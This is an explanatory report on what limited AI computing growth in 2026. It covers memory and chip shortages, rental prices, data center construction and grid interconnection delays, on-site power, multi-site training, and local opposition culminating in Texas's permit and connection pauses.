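### The memory shortage through 2026

HBM is made from DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so making more HBM sharply reduces the supply of other DRAM. CNAS reports that some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 percent in 2025. Memory makers had cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, and in 2026 they lacked the factories to respond.

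The price increases weakened one incentive to make HBM. Suppliers sell it at contracted prices, and by March 2026 ordinary DRAM had become so expensive that its profit margins were close to or above those on HBM. Chiam and colleagues expect AI chip designers to have to pay more in the next negotiations, for 2027, to get memory makers to move more wafers to HBM. Until then, offering more money may not help much, because long-term contracts already cover much of the capacity and, as CNAS notes, make some of it unavailable at any price. According to Epoch AI, major customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even the lithography machines in them, which suggests they don't expect the shortage to end soon.

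Lower sales of phones and PCs would free only a little memory. Chiam and colleagues expect consumer shipments to fall 10 to 15 percent. A 10 percent fall would release about 3 percent of all DRAM, equal in gigabytes to nearly a third of the year's HBM demand. But the same wafers would yield only a quarter to a third as many gigabytes of HBM, enough to meet 8 to 11 percent of demand. Memory makers have probably already planned for a decline of this size.

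Competition among memory suppliers may also bring some relief. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, a newsletter that draws on early supply-chain estimates, reports that NVIDIA certified three makers of HBM4, the memory generation that Rubin uses, in June 2026. Certification lets NVIDIA buy from more factories but does not add any, and the newsletter still puts SK Hynix's share of Rubin orders at 60 to 70 percent.

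Forecasts of when supply will catch up range from 2027 to 2030:

| Forecast by | What is short | Expected duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC's chief executive, April 2026 | Advanced silicon | Until 2027 |
| Chiam and colleagues, March 2026 | 3 nm silicon | At least two more years |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | HBM | Through 2027 |
| SK Hynix's chief executive, cited by CNAS in May 2026 | Memory | Possibly until 2030 |

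SK Hynix benefits when customers believe its forecast, because buyers who expect years of scarcity will accept higher prices and longer contracts. The date is still plausible. CNAS says an advanced chip factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. If memory factories take about as long, those begun in 2026 will open between 2028 and 2030. Memory makers also have good reason to expand slowly, since repeated overbuilding has reduced the industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones. If those three stay cautious, they will help make the forecast come true.

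New chip factories will not ease the shortage quickly either. TSMC said in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion that year, Scientific American reported. Its first Arizona factory is producing 4 nm chips, and it plans five more there. Customers reserved all the output of the fourth factory before construction began, and they have booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028.

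### Manufacturers' statements and rental prices

TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand for its advanced processes was about three times what it could produce. According to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, he said on a 2026 earnings call that cloud companies had started work on their power supply five or six years earlier and had told him their bottleneck was TSMC's silicon. NVIDIA has said it is building up inventory and ordering early to secure components with long lead times. CNAS cites reports that TSMC turned down requests from NVIDIA and Broadcom for more capacity.

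But orders can exaggerate demand. During the chip shortage that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, customers placed duplicate orders to make sure they got enough chips, and manufacturers ended up with excess capacity. Wei has said he is nervous about whether AI demand is real. His threefold figure may include some orders that customers would cancel if supply improved.

NVIDIA's decisions are harder to dismiss as exaggeration. In March 2026, NVIDIA reportedly moved TSMC capacity from its H200 chip to Rubin when regulatory uncertainty held up H200 sales to China. OpenAI, Google and other American companies had placed orders for Rubin. CNAS, which argues for limiting exports to China, presents this as a direct trade-off between Chinese and American buyers. The H200 uses an older process than Rubin, so the exchange can't be one for one, but the move suggests that NVIDIA had more orders than it could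 fill.

Rental prices provide a check that does not depend on manufacturers. Someone who rents a chip by the hour pays for it immediately and gains nothing by ordering twice. Rents for existing chips normally fall as better ones arrive. AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, which should cut the rent of an existing chip by nearly a quarter a year. Instead, hourly rents for AI chips rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). CNAS found that an H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than several years earlier. SemiAnalysis supplied part of the price data for the CNAS comparison, so that comparison is not fully independent of the firm's forecasts of a shortage.

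Rents reflect the scarcity of chips that are installed and running, so a shortage of electricity, finished buildings or memory could raise them. They are also a better guide to what small customers face than to what a large developer with a multi-year contract faces. When Chiam and colleagues asked every small cloud company they knew for a modest cluster, all the capacity was taken.

Supply kept growing throughout the shortage, though newly sold computing power is growing 2.5x a year, well below the roughly 6x of 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

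### Why the largest training run can go ahead anyway

At the end of 2025, the world had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, with each chip counted as the number of H100s that would match its computing power. The 200,000-chip training run in the earlier example would have occupied 1.25 percent of them. A developer that outbids other users can therefore assemble a record cluster even during a global chip shortage.

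Leading developers could still take over plenty of compute from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied frontier developers together used less than half. The rest served smaller AI companies, recommendation systems and other uses. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. This gave it a very large cluster without waiting for TSMC to make more chips or SK Hynix to make more memory, though Epoch AI suspects it paid a large premium.

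This reserve will eventually run out. OpenAI's computing power has grown about 4x a year, while the world's grew about 3x in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20 percent of the world's computing power and kept outgrowing the total by that margin, they would hold about 40 percent after two and a half years and more than 80 percent after five. From then on, they could grow only about as fast as world production. Not all of the reserve is for sale, either. Five large technology companies owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they need much of it for their own products.

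World totals are a poor guide to how many chips a particular developer has. Epoch AI's component estimates are for companies that design chips, and NVIDIA sells to nearly every developer. Anthropic rents chips designed by NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, so no single designer's output corresponds to its supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives estimates by user, but the ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are wide because outsiders do not know how their parent companies divide their chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, the part of world supply that Epoch AI can't assign to the four designers includes purchases by other companies, stocks held by suppliers and errors in the estimates, so it is not a measure of spare capacity.

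Delays between production and use also make it harder to connect a component shortage to a particular training run. Memory goes into a chip about eight weeks before the chip is sold, and Epoch AI allows another one or two quarters before the chip is running in a data center. For the pretraining run that Anthropic moved from November to January, the last chips running by the original date would have had their memory installed between roughly March and June 2026, but Epoch AI's component estimates end in December 2025.

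## What construction and grid data show about power

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 that his problem was a lack of "warm shells" (buildings ready to power chips), not a lack of chips, and that chips could pile up in inventory as a result. Cloud companies, however, told TSMC's chief executive that silicon was their bottleneck. Construction and grid records give some idea of how common Nadella's problem is.

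### What the trackers count

Sightline Climate, a data firm, tracks announced data centers larger than 50 MW worldwide. In early 2026 its database held 777 projects with 190 GW of capacity, according to Utility Dive (2026). About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW, were due to open that year. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that in February only 5 GW of that capacity was under construction, while up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction. Building usually takes 12 to 18 months, so Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of the year's capacity to be late.

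That forecast is milder than the figures behind it suggest, since 11 GW is 69 percent of 16 GW. For no more than half to be late, developers would have to finish, within ten months, at least 3 GW that they had not visibly begun. Sightline may instead have missed some construction, as SemiAnalysis argued in June. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that satellite images showed more than 5 GW under construction for the two largest cloud companies alone. Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by about 1 percent for buildings that cloud companies own and by less than 5 percent for those they rent. SemiAnalysis sells a rival tracker, and a stable forecast can still be wrong, but its satellite images are better evidence of how much is under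 construction than a list of announcements.

Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, tracks an earlier stage, the pipeline of disclosed American projects. *'A bend in the trajectory'* (Munis, 2026) reports that developers added 25 GW in the fourth quarter of 2025, half as much as in the third. The pipeline still ended the year at 241 GW, up from 93 GW, with about a third under active development. Wood Mackenzie attributes the slowdown to developers turning to projects they already had. Fewer new plans don't necessarily mean less building, and 25 GW is still more than twice the most that developers have ever started building in one quarter.

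Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) used satellite counts to estimate that 65 GW of American data centers were operating and 58 GW were under construction in November 2026. Developers had started building a record 11.7 GW in the second quarter, then 8.4 GW in the third and 4.6 GW in October alone. The 65 GW includes data centers of every age, so it doesn't measure how much opened during 2026.

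The real-estate firm CBRE reported 5.99 GW of data center capacity under construction at the end of 2025, slightly less than a year before, according to Business Report's *Is America’s data center boom slowing down?* CBRE focuses on rented space in established markets, while much of the AI building boom is on private campuses in places such as West Texas. Worldwide, the research firm DatacenterHawk counted 77 GW of rented capacity by the third quarter of 2026, compared with 51 GW for 2025, according to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026), but that count includes space leased before it was finished.

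| Tracker | What it counts | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sightline Climate | Announced sites above 50 MW, worldwide | 16 GW due in 2026, 5 GW of it under construction in February |
| Wood Mackenzie | Disclosed US projects | 241 GW at the end of 2025, a third under active development |
| CBRE | Mainly rented space in established US markets | 5.99 GW under construction at the end of 2025 |
| Cleanview | US sites visible by satellite | 58 GW under construction in November 2026 |
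| DatacenterHawk | Rented space, finished or leased in advance, worldwide | 77 GW by the third quarter of 2026 |

Vacancy rates are a simpler sign of scarcity. DatacenterHawk's global rate fell from 3.5 to 1.8 percent in a year, and CBRE's rate for the main American markets was 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*. Customers are taking new space as fast as developers can finish it.

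### Why announcements overstate both plans and failures

Goldman Sachs points out that data center developers often apply in several regions at once and build only on the best site. Suppose a developer wants one 500 MW campus and applies in three states. A tracker that counts announcements would show 1,500 MW planned. When the developer picks one site and drops the other two, the tracker would show 1,000 MW cancelled. That is a failure rate of two thirds, even though the developer built all the capacity it wanted.

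Phased projects cause a similar error. Cloudburst, a campus in San Marcos, Texas, is planned to reach 1.2 GW, but its developer promised only 50 MW for 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that listed the full 1.2 GW for that year. Anyone relying on those estimates would first overstate supply by 1,150 MW and then report the same 1,150 MW as late.

Applications for grid connections are even more speculative. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had requests from large users for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand. Data centers accounted for over 87 percent of the requested power, and SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of that data center demand phantom.

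Discounting announced capacity helps, and analysts discount distant plans most. The energy research firm Rystad Energy expects developers to complete 121 of the 300 GW they have announced in the United States for 2027 to 2030 (*Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline*, 2026). Its figures imply that about two thirds of the capacity announced for 2027 and 2028 will open in those years, but only a quarter of the capacity announced for 2029 and 2030 will.

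Some lateness is also normal. Goldman Sachs found that about 72 percent of data centers due within a year have historically opened on time, and it expects about 60 percent to do so in the coming year. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that in 2025, 26 percent of the 110 projects in Sightline's count were late and developers quietly changed the dates of another 10 percent. A forecast that 40 percent will be late should therefore be compared with the usual rate of about 28 percent, not with zero.

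Delays at real projects tend to last months. DataOne, a developer building a campus in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, promised 100 MW by the end of 2025 and had about 25 MW running in mid-December. The shell of the building went up quickly, but suppliers delivered late and the cooling equipment took much longer to install. DataOne planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months but needed 10 or 11, a pace that Knuhtsen and colleagues still call fast for the industry. A six-month delay is about four times as long as Anthropic's six-week pause.

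### Connecting a data center to the grid

A load of several hundred megawatts can overload lines and transformers far from the site, so a utility has to study it before agreeing to serve it. Procedures differ by region, but interconnection usually involves five steps:

1. The developer applies to the local utility, naming a site, a maximum load and a start date. Texas Senate Bill 6 also requires proof that the developer controls the land and a study fee of at least $100,000.
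2. Engineers at the utility or grid operator simulate the grid with the new load. They check whether any equipment would overload at times of peak demand, or if a major line failed.
3. The engineers list the new lines, substations and other equipment that the load requires, with a cost and a schedule.
4. The developer signs a contract and posts security. Virginia will require 14-year commitments and up to $1.5 million per megawatt for contracts signed from January 2027, which could mean $750 million for a 500 MW campus.
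5. The utility builds the upgrades, tests the connection and begins to supply power, often in stages.

Speculative connection requests delay other applicants because engineers normally assume that earlier applicants will connect. When one withdraws, engineers may have to redo the studies for later applicants.

The whole process now takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) use waits of 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state. Those figures are for new power plants, which Newkirk and colleagues call the best available stand-in for data centers. Waits for plants and data centers are also connected, because a utility may be unable to serve a new data center campus until someone builds a plant to supply it.

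A contract with a utility doesn't guarantee that there will be a plant to supply the power. By the end of 2025, large users in the United States had signed construction or supply agreements for 183 GW, according to T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing Growth* (2026). But 58 percent of that capacity was contracted with utilities that own only the wires and have no duty to secure generation. In PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia, Pennsylvania and Ohio, utilities have promised large users three times as much power as Wood Mackenzie expects from the new plants waiting to connect.

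Waiting for equipment adds further delay. Transformers raise voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it for use, so both power plants and data centers need them. The step-up transformers that power plants use take more than three years to arrive on average, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*. One small part can delay a whole transformer. The German manufacturer Reinhausen quotes three to five years for the bushings of a tap changer, the device that adjusts a transformer's voltage. Hitachi Energy announced a new transformer factory in Virginia in September 2025 but does not expect to open it until 2028.

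Newkirk and colleagues cite waiting lists of four to seven years for gas turbines, depending on the model, although the shortest delivery time a manufacturer has reported is three years. Buyers can often reserve a place in the queue for on-site generators by paying 10 to 15 percent in advance. This favors rich companies with firm plans and pushes poorer or less certain buyers further back.

The federal government has begun pressing to change the grid rules. On 18 June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity, issued "show-cause" orders to all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Each operator had to defend its rules for connecting large users or propose better ones. The orders open legal proceedings but don't connect anyone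 by themselves. They also don't cover two of the country's five largest data center markets. Georgia has no regional grid operator, and ERCOT, the Texas operator that paused approvals of large connections in August, is mostly outside FERC's authority. Even quick reform wouldn't ease the transformer shortage.

### Generating power on site

About half of the data center capacity planned in Texas will generate at least some of its own power, according to Rystad Energy. Newkirk and colleagues studied when that makes sense. They modelled a data center with 100,000 H100 chips and a peak load of about 131 MW at 4,317 locations across the continental United States, simulating its demand and cooling hour by hour. At each location, they compared a grid connection with three off-grid designs: gas turbines with diesel backup, solar panels and batteries on alternating current (AC), and the same solar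 setup on direct current (DC). The off-grid designs had to cover the full load in at least 99 percent of hours.

Solar panels, batteries and chips all use DC, so an all-DC site avoids the equipment and losses of converting power to AC and back. This cut the lifetime cost of energy by 18 percent on average. In West Texas, DC solar cost 27 cents per kilowatt-hour and AC solar 33 cents. Grid power was usually much cheaper than either, at 5.5 cents in Houston.

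Speed reverses the ranking. Newkirk and colleagues assume that a solar site takes two years to build. A gas plant takes four, because the turbine needs 36 months to arrive and about 30 percent of a 40-month construction job has to wait for it, which adds 12 months. They then charge each option for the chips that sit idle in the meantime:

adjusted cost of energy = (construction + operation + value of idle chips) ÷ electricity delivered,

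with all future amounts discounted at 7 percent a year. An idle chip costs $2.40 an hour, the market rent for an H100, so 100,000 of them cost $2.1 billion a year.

In a rough calculation with Texas prices, the servers draw about 91 MW on average, or 0.8 terawatt-hours a year. Paying 27 cents per kilowatt-hour for solar power instead of 5.5 cents for grid power adds about $170 million a year, or about $2 billion over 25 years, discounted at 7 percent. If solar is ready one year before the grid, the gain roughly equals the extra cost. If it is ready three years before, the gain easily exceeds it.

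DC solar was cheapest in 85 percent of the mapped locations and the grid in 15 percent. When Newkirk and colleagues assumed that a gas plant takes three years, DC solar was cheapest in 55 percent, gas in 35 percent and the grid in 9 percent.

These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that 100,000 chips are waiting from the day construction starts. Few developers would buy that many chips years ahead. Most would order later or install the chips elsewhere, and if chips are the binding constraint, getting power sooner gains nothing. The $2.40 also has to cover the cost of the chip, so a developer who hasn't bought one yet loses less from a delay. At half the locations, solar is a worse choice than the grid once a chip-hour is worth less than about $1.61. The study also assumes that land is easy to get and that suppliers can deliver DC equipment at a scale nobody has tested. It makes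 a good case that a developer with chips in storage should pay a lot for early power, but a weaker case that most new data centers should run on solar.

Many developers have chosen gas power, which can run into permit and pipeline problems. Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that Oracle and the developer STACK are building as part of OpenAI's Stargate programme, was to have two gas plants on site. The permit applications proposed a limit for each plant just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the point at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026, Oracle withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which emit far less but still need gas.

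The gas pipeline also faced regulatory problems. In March, the state refused to let it cross public land, which forced a change of route, and in May FERC opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate of first power from 2027 to 2029, although in June Oracle was still promising power in the first half of 2027. At 400,000 dekatherms a day, the pipeline would supply about 2.4 GW of electricity if the fuel cells are 50 percent efficient, so the lack of one pipeline can hold up as much power as a very large campus uses. Oracle still depended on regulators after leaving the grid.

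### Using less power at peak times

A grid operator plans for the few hours a year when demand is highest. If a data center agrees to cut its load in those hours, the operator may be able to connect it before finishing every upgrade. Texas Senate Bill 6 makes such cuts a condition for large users, and Anthropic has promised to reduce its power use during peak demand.

The lost computing time can be small. One percent is 88 hours of a year, or about 35 hours of the 145-day training run in the earlier example. In Newkirk and colleagues' model, raising off-grid uptime from 99 to 99.9 percent wasn't worth the cost at any location, so a developer has little reason to care much about losing the last one percent of hours. The timing is harder to manage. Peak hours tend to cluster in heat waves and cold spells, and a run that loses three days in a row may miss a deadline even if the yearly total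 is low.

Batteries can keep the chips running through short cuts in grid power. Supplying the model's 131 MW facility for four hours takes 524 megawatt-hours, just over what two of the large battery units described by Newkirk and colleagues can hold. The batteries would also help smooth the swings in demand during AI training, when thousands of chips start and stop calculating together and demand can jump within milliseconds. S&P Global (2026) lists this among the main uses of batteries at data centers.

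### Training across several sites

A developer without enough power at one campus can also split a training run among several. *PowerScale* (Mehboob and Zink, 2026) reports that Microsoft links data centers in different states for this purpose and that Google has trained its largest models across metropolitan areas. Each site can train its own copy of the model on part of the data. The sites then average their results and start the next round from that average.

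Moving the results takes time:

transfer time = signal delay + (size of the update ÷ speed of the link).

A signal takes about 16 milliseconds to make the round trip between sites 1,600 kilometres apart. Sending the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, about 810 gigabytes, takes another 6.5 seconds over a one-terabit-per-second link. The amount of data matters far more than the distance, so sites can save a lot of transfer time by training for longer between exchanges. In a simple setup, the faster sites also have to wait for the slowest one in every round, and their idle chips keep drawing power.

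Mehboob and Zink designed PowerScale to reduce both problems. The system groups sites that are close together and have similar amounts of spare power. Sites within a group wait for one another and combine their results locally. Each group then sends one update to a central computer without waiting for the other groups, and sends updates less often as the model converges.

Mehboob and Zink tested this on 100 simulated sites. PowerScale trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, to 94 percent accuracy with 3.9 times less energy than the standard method, in which every site reports to the centre in every round. It used about 2.4 times less energy than PowerTrip, an earlier system that chooses which sites take part, but training took nearly as long. On a text-prediction task, PowerScale used only 1.15 times less energy than PowerTrip.

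The tests are weak evidence about frontier models because ResNet-18 and the other two models are tiny, and the simulated update was 1.5 gigabytes, less than a five-hundredth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B's parameters. Mehboob and Zink also compared PowerScale only with other ways of using scattered sites, so their results don't show how much slower such a run would be than one on a single campus with the same total power. Microsoft's and Google's use of multi-site training is better evidence that it works at large scale. Multi-site training lets a developer combine power it already has, but each site still needs its own connection, building and chips.

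### The largest sites and the needs of 2030

Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data center in September 2026, at about 946 MW. That is nearly three times the peak power need of the 200,000-chip run in the earlier example. However, Bengio and colleagues project that the largest runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW, which is 4 to 17 times the power of Colossus 2.

Computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months. If that continues and chips become 40 percent more efficient each year, power use at the largest site would double about every ten months, reaching 4 GW around May 2028 and 16 GW at the start of 2030. If power use took 18 months to double, it would reach 4 GW in late 2029 and 16 GW in 2032. A developer could still train on several campuses at once, so slower growth would not necessarily rule out the largest runs.

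The record can keep rising this fast even when up to half of all projects are late, partly because the delays cut into very high planned growth. If half of Sightline's 16 GW slipped past 2026, the other 8 GW would still be a third more than the nearly 6 GW that opened in 2025. If every project slipped by six months in a market that planned to double each year, capacity would always be 29 percent below plan but would still double every year.

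The record depends on the most successful project, not the average one. If five developers each have an independent 50 percent chance of opening a gigawatt site on time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 percent. A shared cause of delay, such as a lack of turbines, would lower that figure because the projects would tend to fail together.

The shortage also affects some companies more than others. Large cloud companies hold land in several places, order transformers before they start building and can pay to keep their place in a queue. Newer developers, many with very large speculative projects, account for 39 percent of Wood Mackenzie's pipeline. They are more likely to have to wait when equipment runs short, and their late projects count in the totals even if no frontier AI developer was relying on them.

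But some frontier developers rely on newer builders. Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner, missed its target of delivering 250 MW to the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2025 because of permits, bad weather and a redesign for NVIDIA's GB200 systems. To tell whether a power delay affected a particular training run, an outsider needs to know which building the developer planned to use and when that building got power. The largest project that Cleanview saw start in October 2026 was a 720 MW campus in West Virginia for Anthropic. At typical building times, it will open between late 2027 and spring 2028. It could limit what Anthropic trains then, but it cannot have caused the company to move a training run from November 2026 to January 2027.

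## Permits, moratoria and local opposition to data centers

A developer that has chips, money and a promise of electricity still needs permission to build. In the United States, several public bodies must approve a project, and opponents may need to persuade only one of them to refuse. Opponents are succeeding more often. Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) cites a count by the publication Heatmap, which attributes two cancellations to local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025.

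### Where residents can stop a project

| Approval | Who usually decides | What residents can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land use and zoning | City, township or county | Speak at hearings, force a referendum, vote out officials, sue |
| Water supply | Local utility or water authority, sometimes a state agency | Press the council or water board to refuse service |
| Air permits for turbines and generators | State environmental agency | File comments, request a hearing, appeal |
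| Grid connection | Utility and grid operator, under a state commission | Contest electricity rates; in some states, elect the commissioners |
| Tax breaks and sale of public land | Local council or state legislature | Lobby, or vote on the terms |

Residents have the most influence over land use. Developers often put large campuses on farmland, which the local authority must first rezone, and elected officials have wide discretion to refuse. An environmental agency has less discretion because it generally has to grant a permit to an applicant that meets the legal limits. Residents have little say over a single grid connection, but in Georgia they elect the utility regulators. Peter Hubbard won one of those seats in November 2025 after voters told him that data centers were a close second to affordability among their concerns, according to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance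 to data centers* (2025).

A local refusal isn't always final. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center that is part of OpenAI's Stargate programme, but construction began weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported. The developer had sued the township, which settled.

Opponents also have to act early. Once a project has its final approvals, state law often protects it from later restrictions, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

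### Counting blocked and delayed projects

Most headlines about local opposition rely on Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. The company sells risk analysis to AI companies, but Miquel Vila, who wrote the reports, told WIRED that no client pays for this work. Data Center Watch searches news reports, legal filings and social media for data center projects that opponents have blocked or delayed, and adds up their value. The average in the last column is the total value divided by the number of projects.

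| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 17 | $98 billion | $5.8 billion |
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion | $3.3 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) called the jump in local opposition early that year a structural shift, not a cyclical spike. In the second quarter, the number of affected projects fell by 40 percent and their value by 48 percent, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The number of opposition groups had more than doubled in the first quarter, from 396 to 833, according to Fortune (2026), but then rose only to 843.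 One calmer quarter doesn't show that opposition has peaked, but it does suggest that the first-quarter figures are a poor basis for extrapolation.

The dollar totals overstate what opponents have stopped because they include delayed projects. For the earliest count, Exponent (2025) gives $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. News headlines often call the whole sum "blocked". A delay can also be short. One $17 billion project near Atlanta, which made up a sixth of that quarter's total, entered the count after the county imposed a 180-day moratorium.

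It is also hard to establish that opposition caused the delays and cancellations. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* describes opposition as a frequent factor in them, which doesn't imply that the projects would otherwise have gone ahead. If a developer loses one site and builds in the next county, the total still includes the full value of the lost site. Announced values are also unreliable because many developers apply in several places for one campus. Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, so it is hard for outsiders to check how it treats a project that stalls in one quarter and is canceled in the next.

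Heatmap Pro, Heatmap's data service, uses a stricter measure, counting only cancellations. The 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 GW, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). That is about 2 percent of the 241 GW that Wood Mackenzie counted in planned American projects at the end of the year. Sightline Climate's worldwide database had only nine cancelled projects in early 2026, Axios reported. Its count may be lower partly because it leaves out sites below 50 MW. These counts are more useful than the dollar totals for estimating lost computing capacity, although a cancelled project can come back somewhere else.

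### What people object to

Polls in 2026 consistently found majorities against data centers nearby, but people who cite them often leave out "nearby". For example, *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, an article by Slade, Stockton and colleagues for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, cites a March Gallup poll as showing that 70 percent of Americans disapprove of data centers. Gallup headlined its results "Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area", a narrower finding, because someone can accept that data centers have to exist and still not want to live beside one.

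Other polls that asked about respondents' own communities found similar majorities:

- Heatmap found 75 percent of the public opposed in August, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).
- Pew Research Center found that six in ten adults would not be comfortable with a new data center in their area, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).
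- Ohio Northern University found 55 percent of Ohio adults opposed in October, and 57 percent in favour of legal restrictions and power caps on the largest sites.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, only one in three Americans approved of the national pace of data center construction, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026).

In an NBC exit poll in November, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The question combined two subjects, so a voter who feared losing a job to AI and one who was angry about an electricity bill would have given the same answer.

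Utility bills come up most often in the interviews. In Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), Jamil Davis, an organizer in northern Florida, says that people he met while canvassing almost always raised utility bills and data centers. Residents fear that they will pay for new lines and power plants that a utility builds for one customer. Slade and colleagues report that 72 percent cited environmental or quality-of-life concerns in the Gallup poll.

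Water use is a more local problem than the national debate suggests. OpenAI's Sam Altman says that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond, but a data center can still strain a town with a small supply. Tom's Hardware describes a project that used 29 million gallons in 15 months before neighbours with low water pressure found out. That is roughly 64,000 gallons a day, too little to count as "high-impact" under a measure that Kansas voters passed in November, which sets the threshold at 100,000 gallons a day.

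Supporters of data centers argue mainly that they create jobs, but estimates of how many differ widely. Oracle's representatives have promised 1,000 long-term jobs at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, while the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run the site at about 100 (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Abilene's sales tax revenue was up 34 percent through May, but rents were up nearly 50 percent, so homeowners and tenants may judge the project very differently.

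Opponents also object to noise, the loss of farmland and pollution from gas turbines, and Capital B reports that developers are more likely to build in communities of color. Some opponents distrust the AI companies. Fear of advanced AI is much less visible in this evidence than fear of a data center's effects on its neighbors.

### Texas's two pauses

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections to the grid in Texas, one of the largest data center markets in the country. He told the Public Utility Commission and the grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center seeking to connect and to allow no connections until the audits were finished. Developers must disclose their financing, ownership, tax breaks, power and water use, and plans for limiting noise and traffic, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026).

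ERCOT postponed Batch Zero, its first group study of large power users, and stopped approving data centers of 75 MW or more to switch on. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that about 300 large data centers could face delays. According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), Governor Abbott's order probably did not apply to about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, including El Paso, or to sites that generate all their own power and never connect to the grid.

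On 21 September, Abbott also told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits for data center projects, FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers* (2026) reported. This closed much of the gap for sites with their own gas plants, which need air permits. Two environmental groups said the agency was slow to comply, reporting that within days it had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects meant to supply data centers. Abbott's press secretary replied that the state had approved no permits. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, the agency said it suspended the permits in question, and it shut down its automated filing system.

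Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium. TCEQ resumed normal permit reviews on 16 November. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* cites a Politico report that one of the agency's first approvals was an air permit for a $24 billion data center that Elon Musk's SpaceX plans at Starbase.

Many people took this as the end of the freeze, but ERCOT had not publicly lifted the pause on grid connections by 28 November, as National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* points out. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the Public Utility Commission plans to discuss them on 17 December. By then the grid pause will have lasted four and a half months, which is short compared with the years a large connection usually takes. But Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January, has said she will keep approvals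 on hold until the legislature passes new laws.

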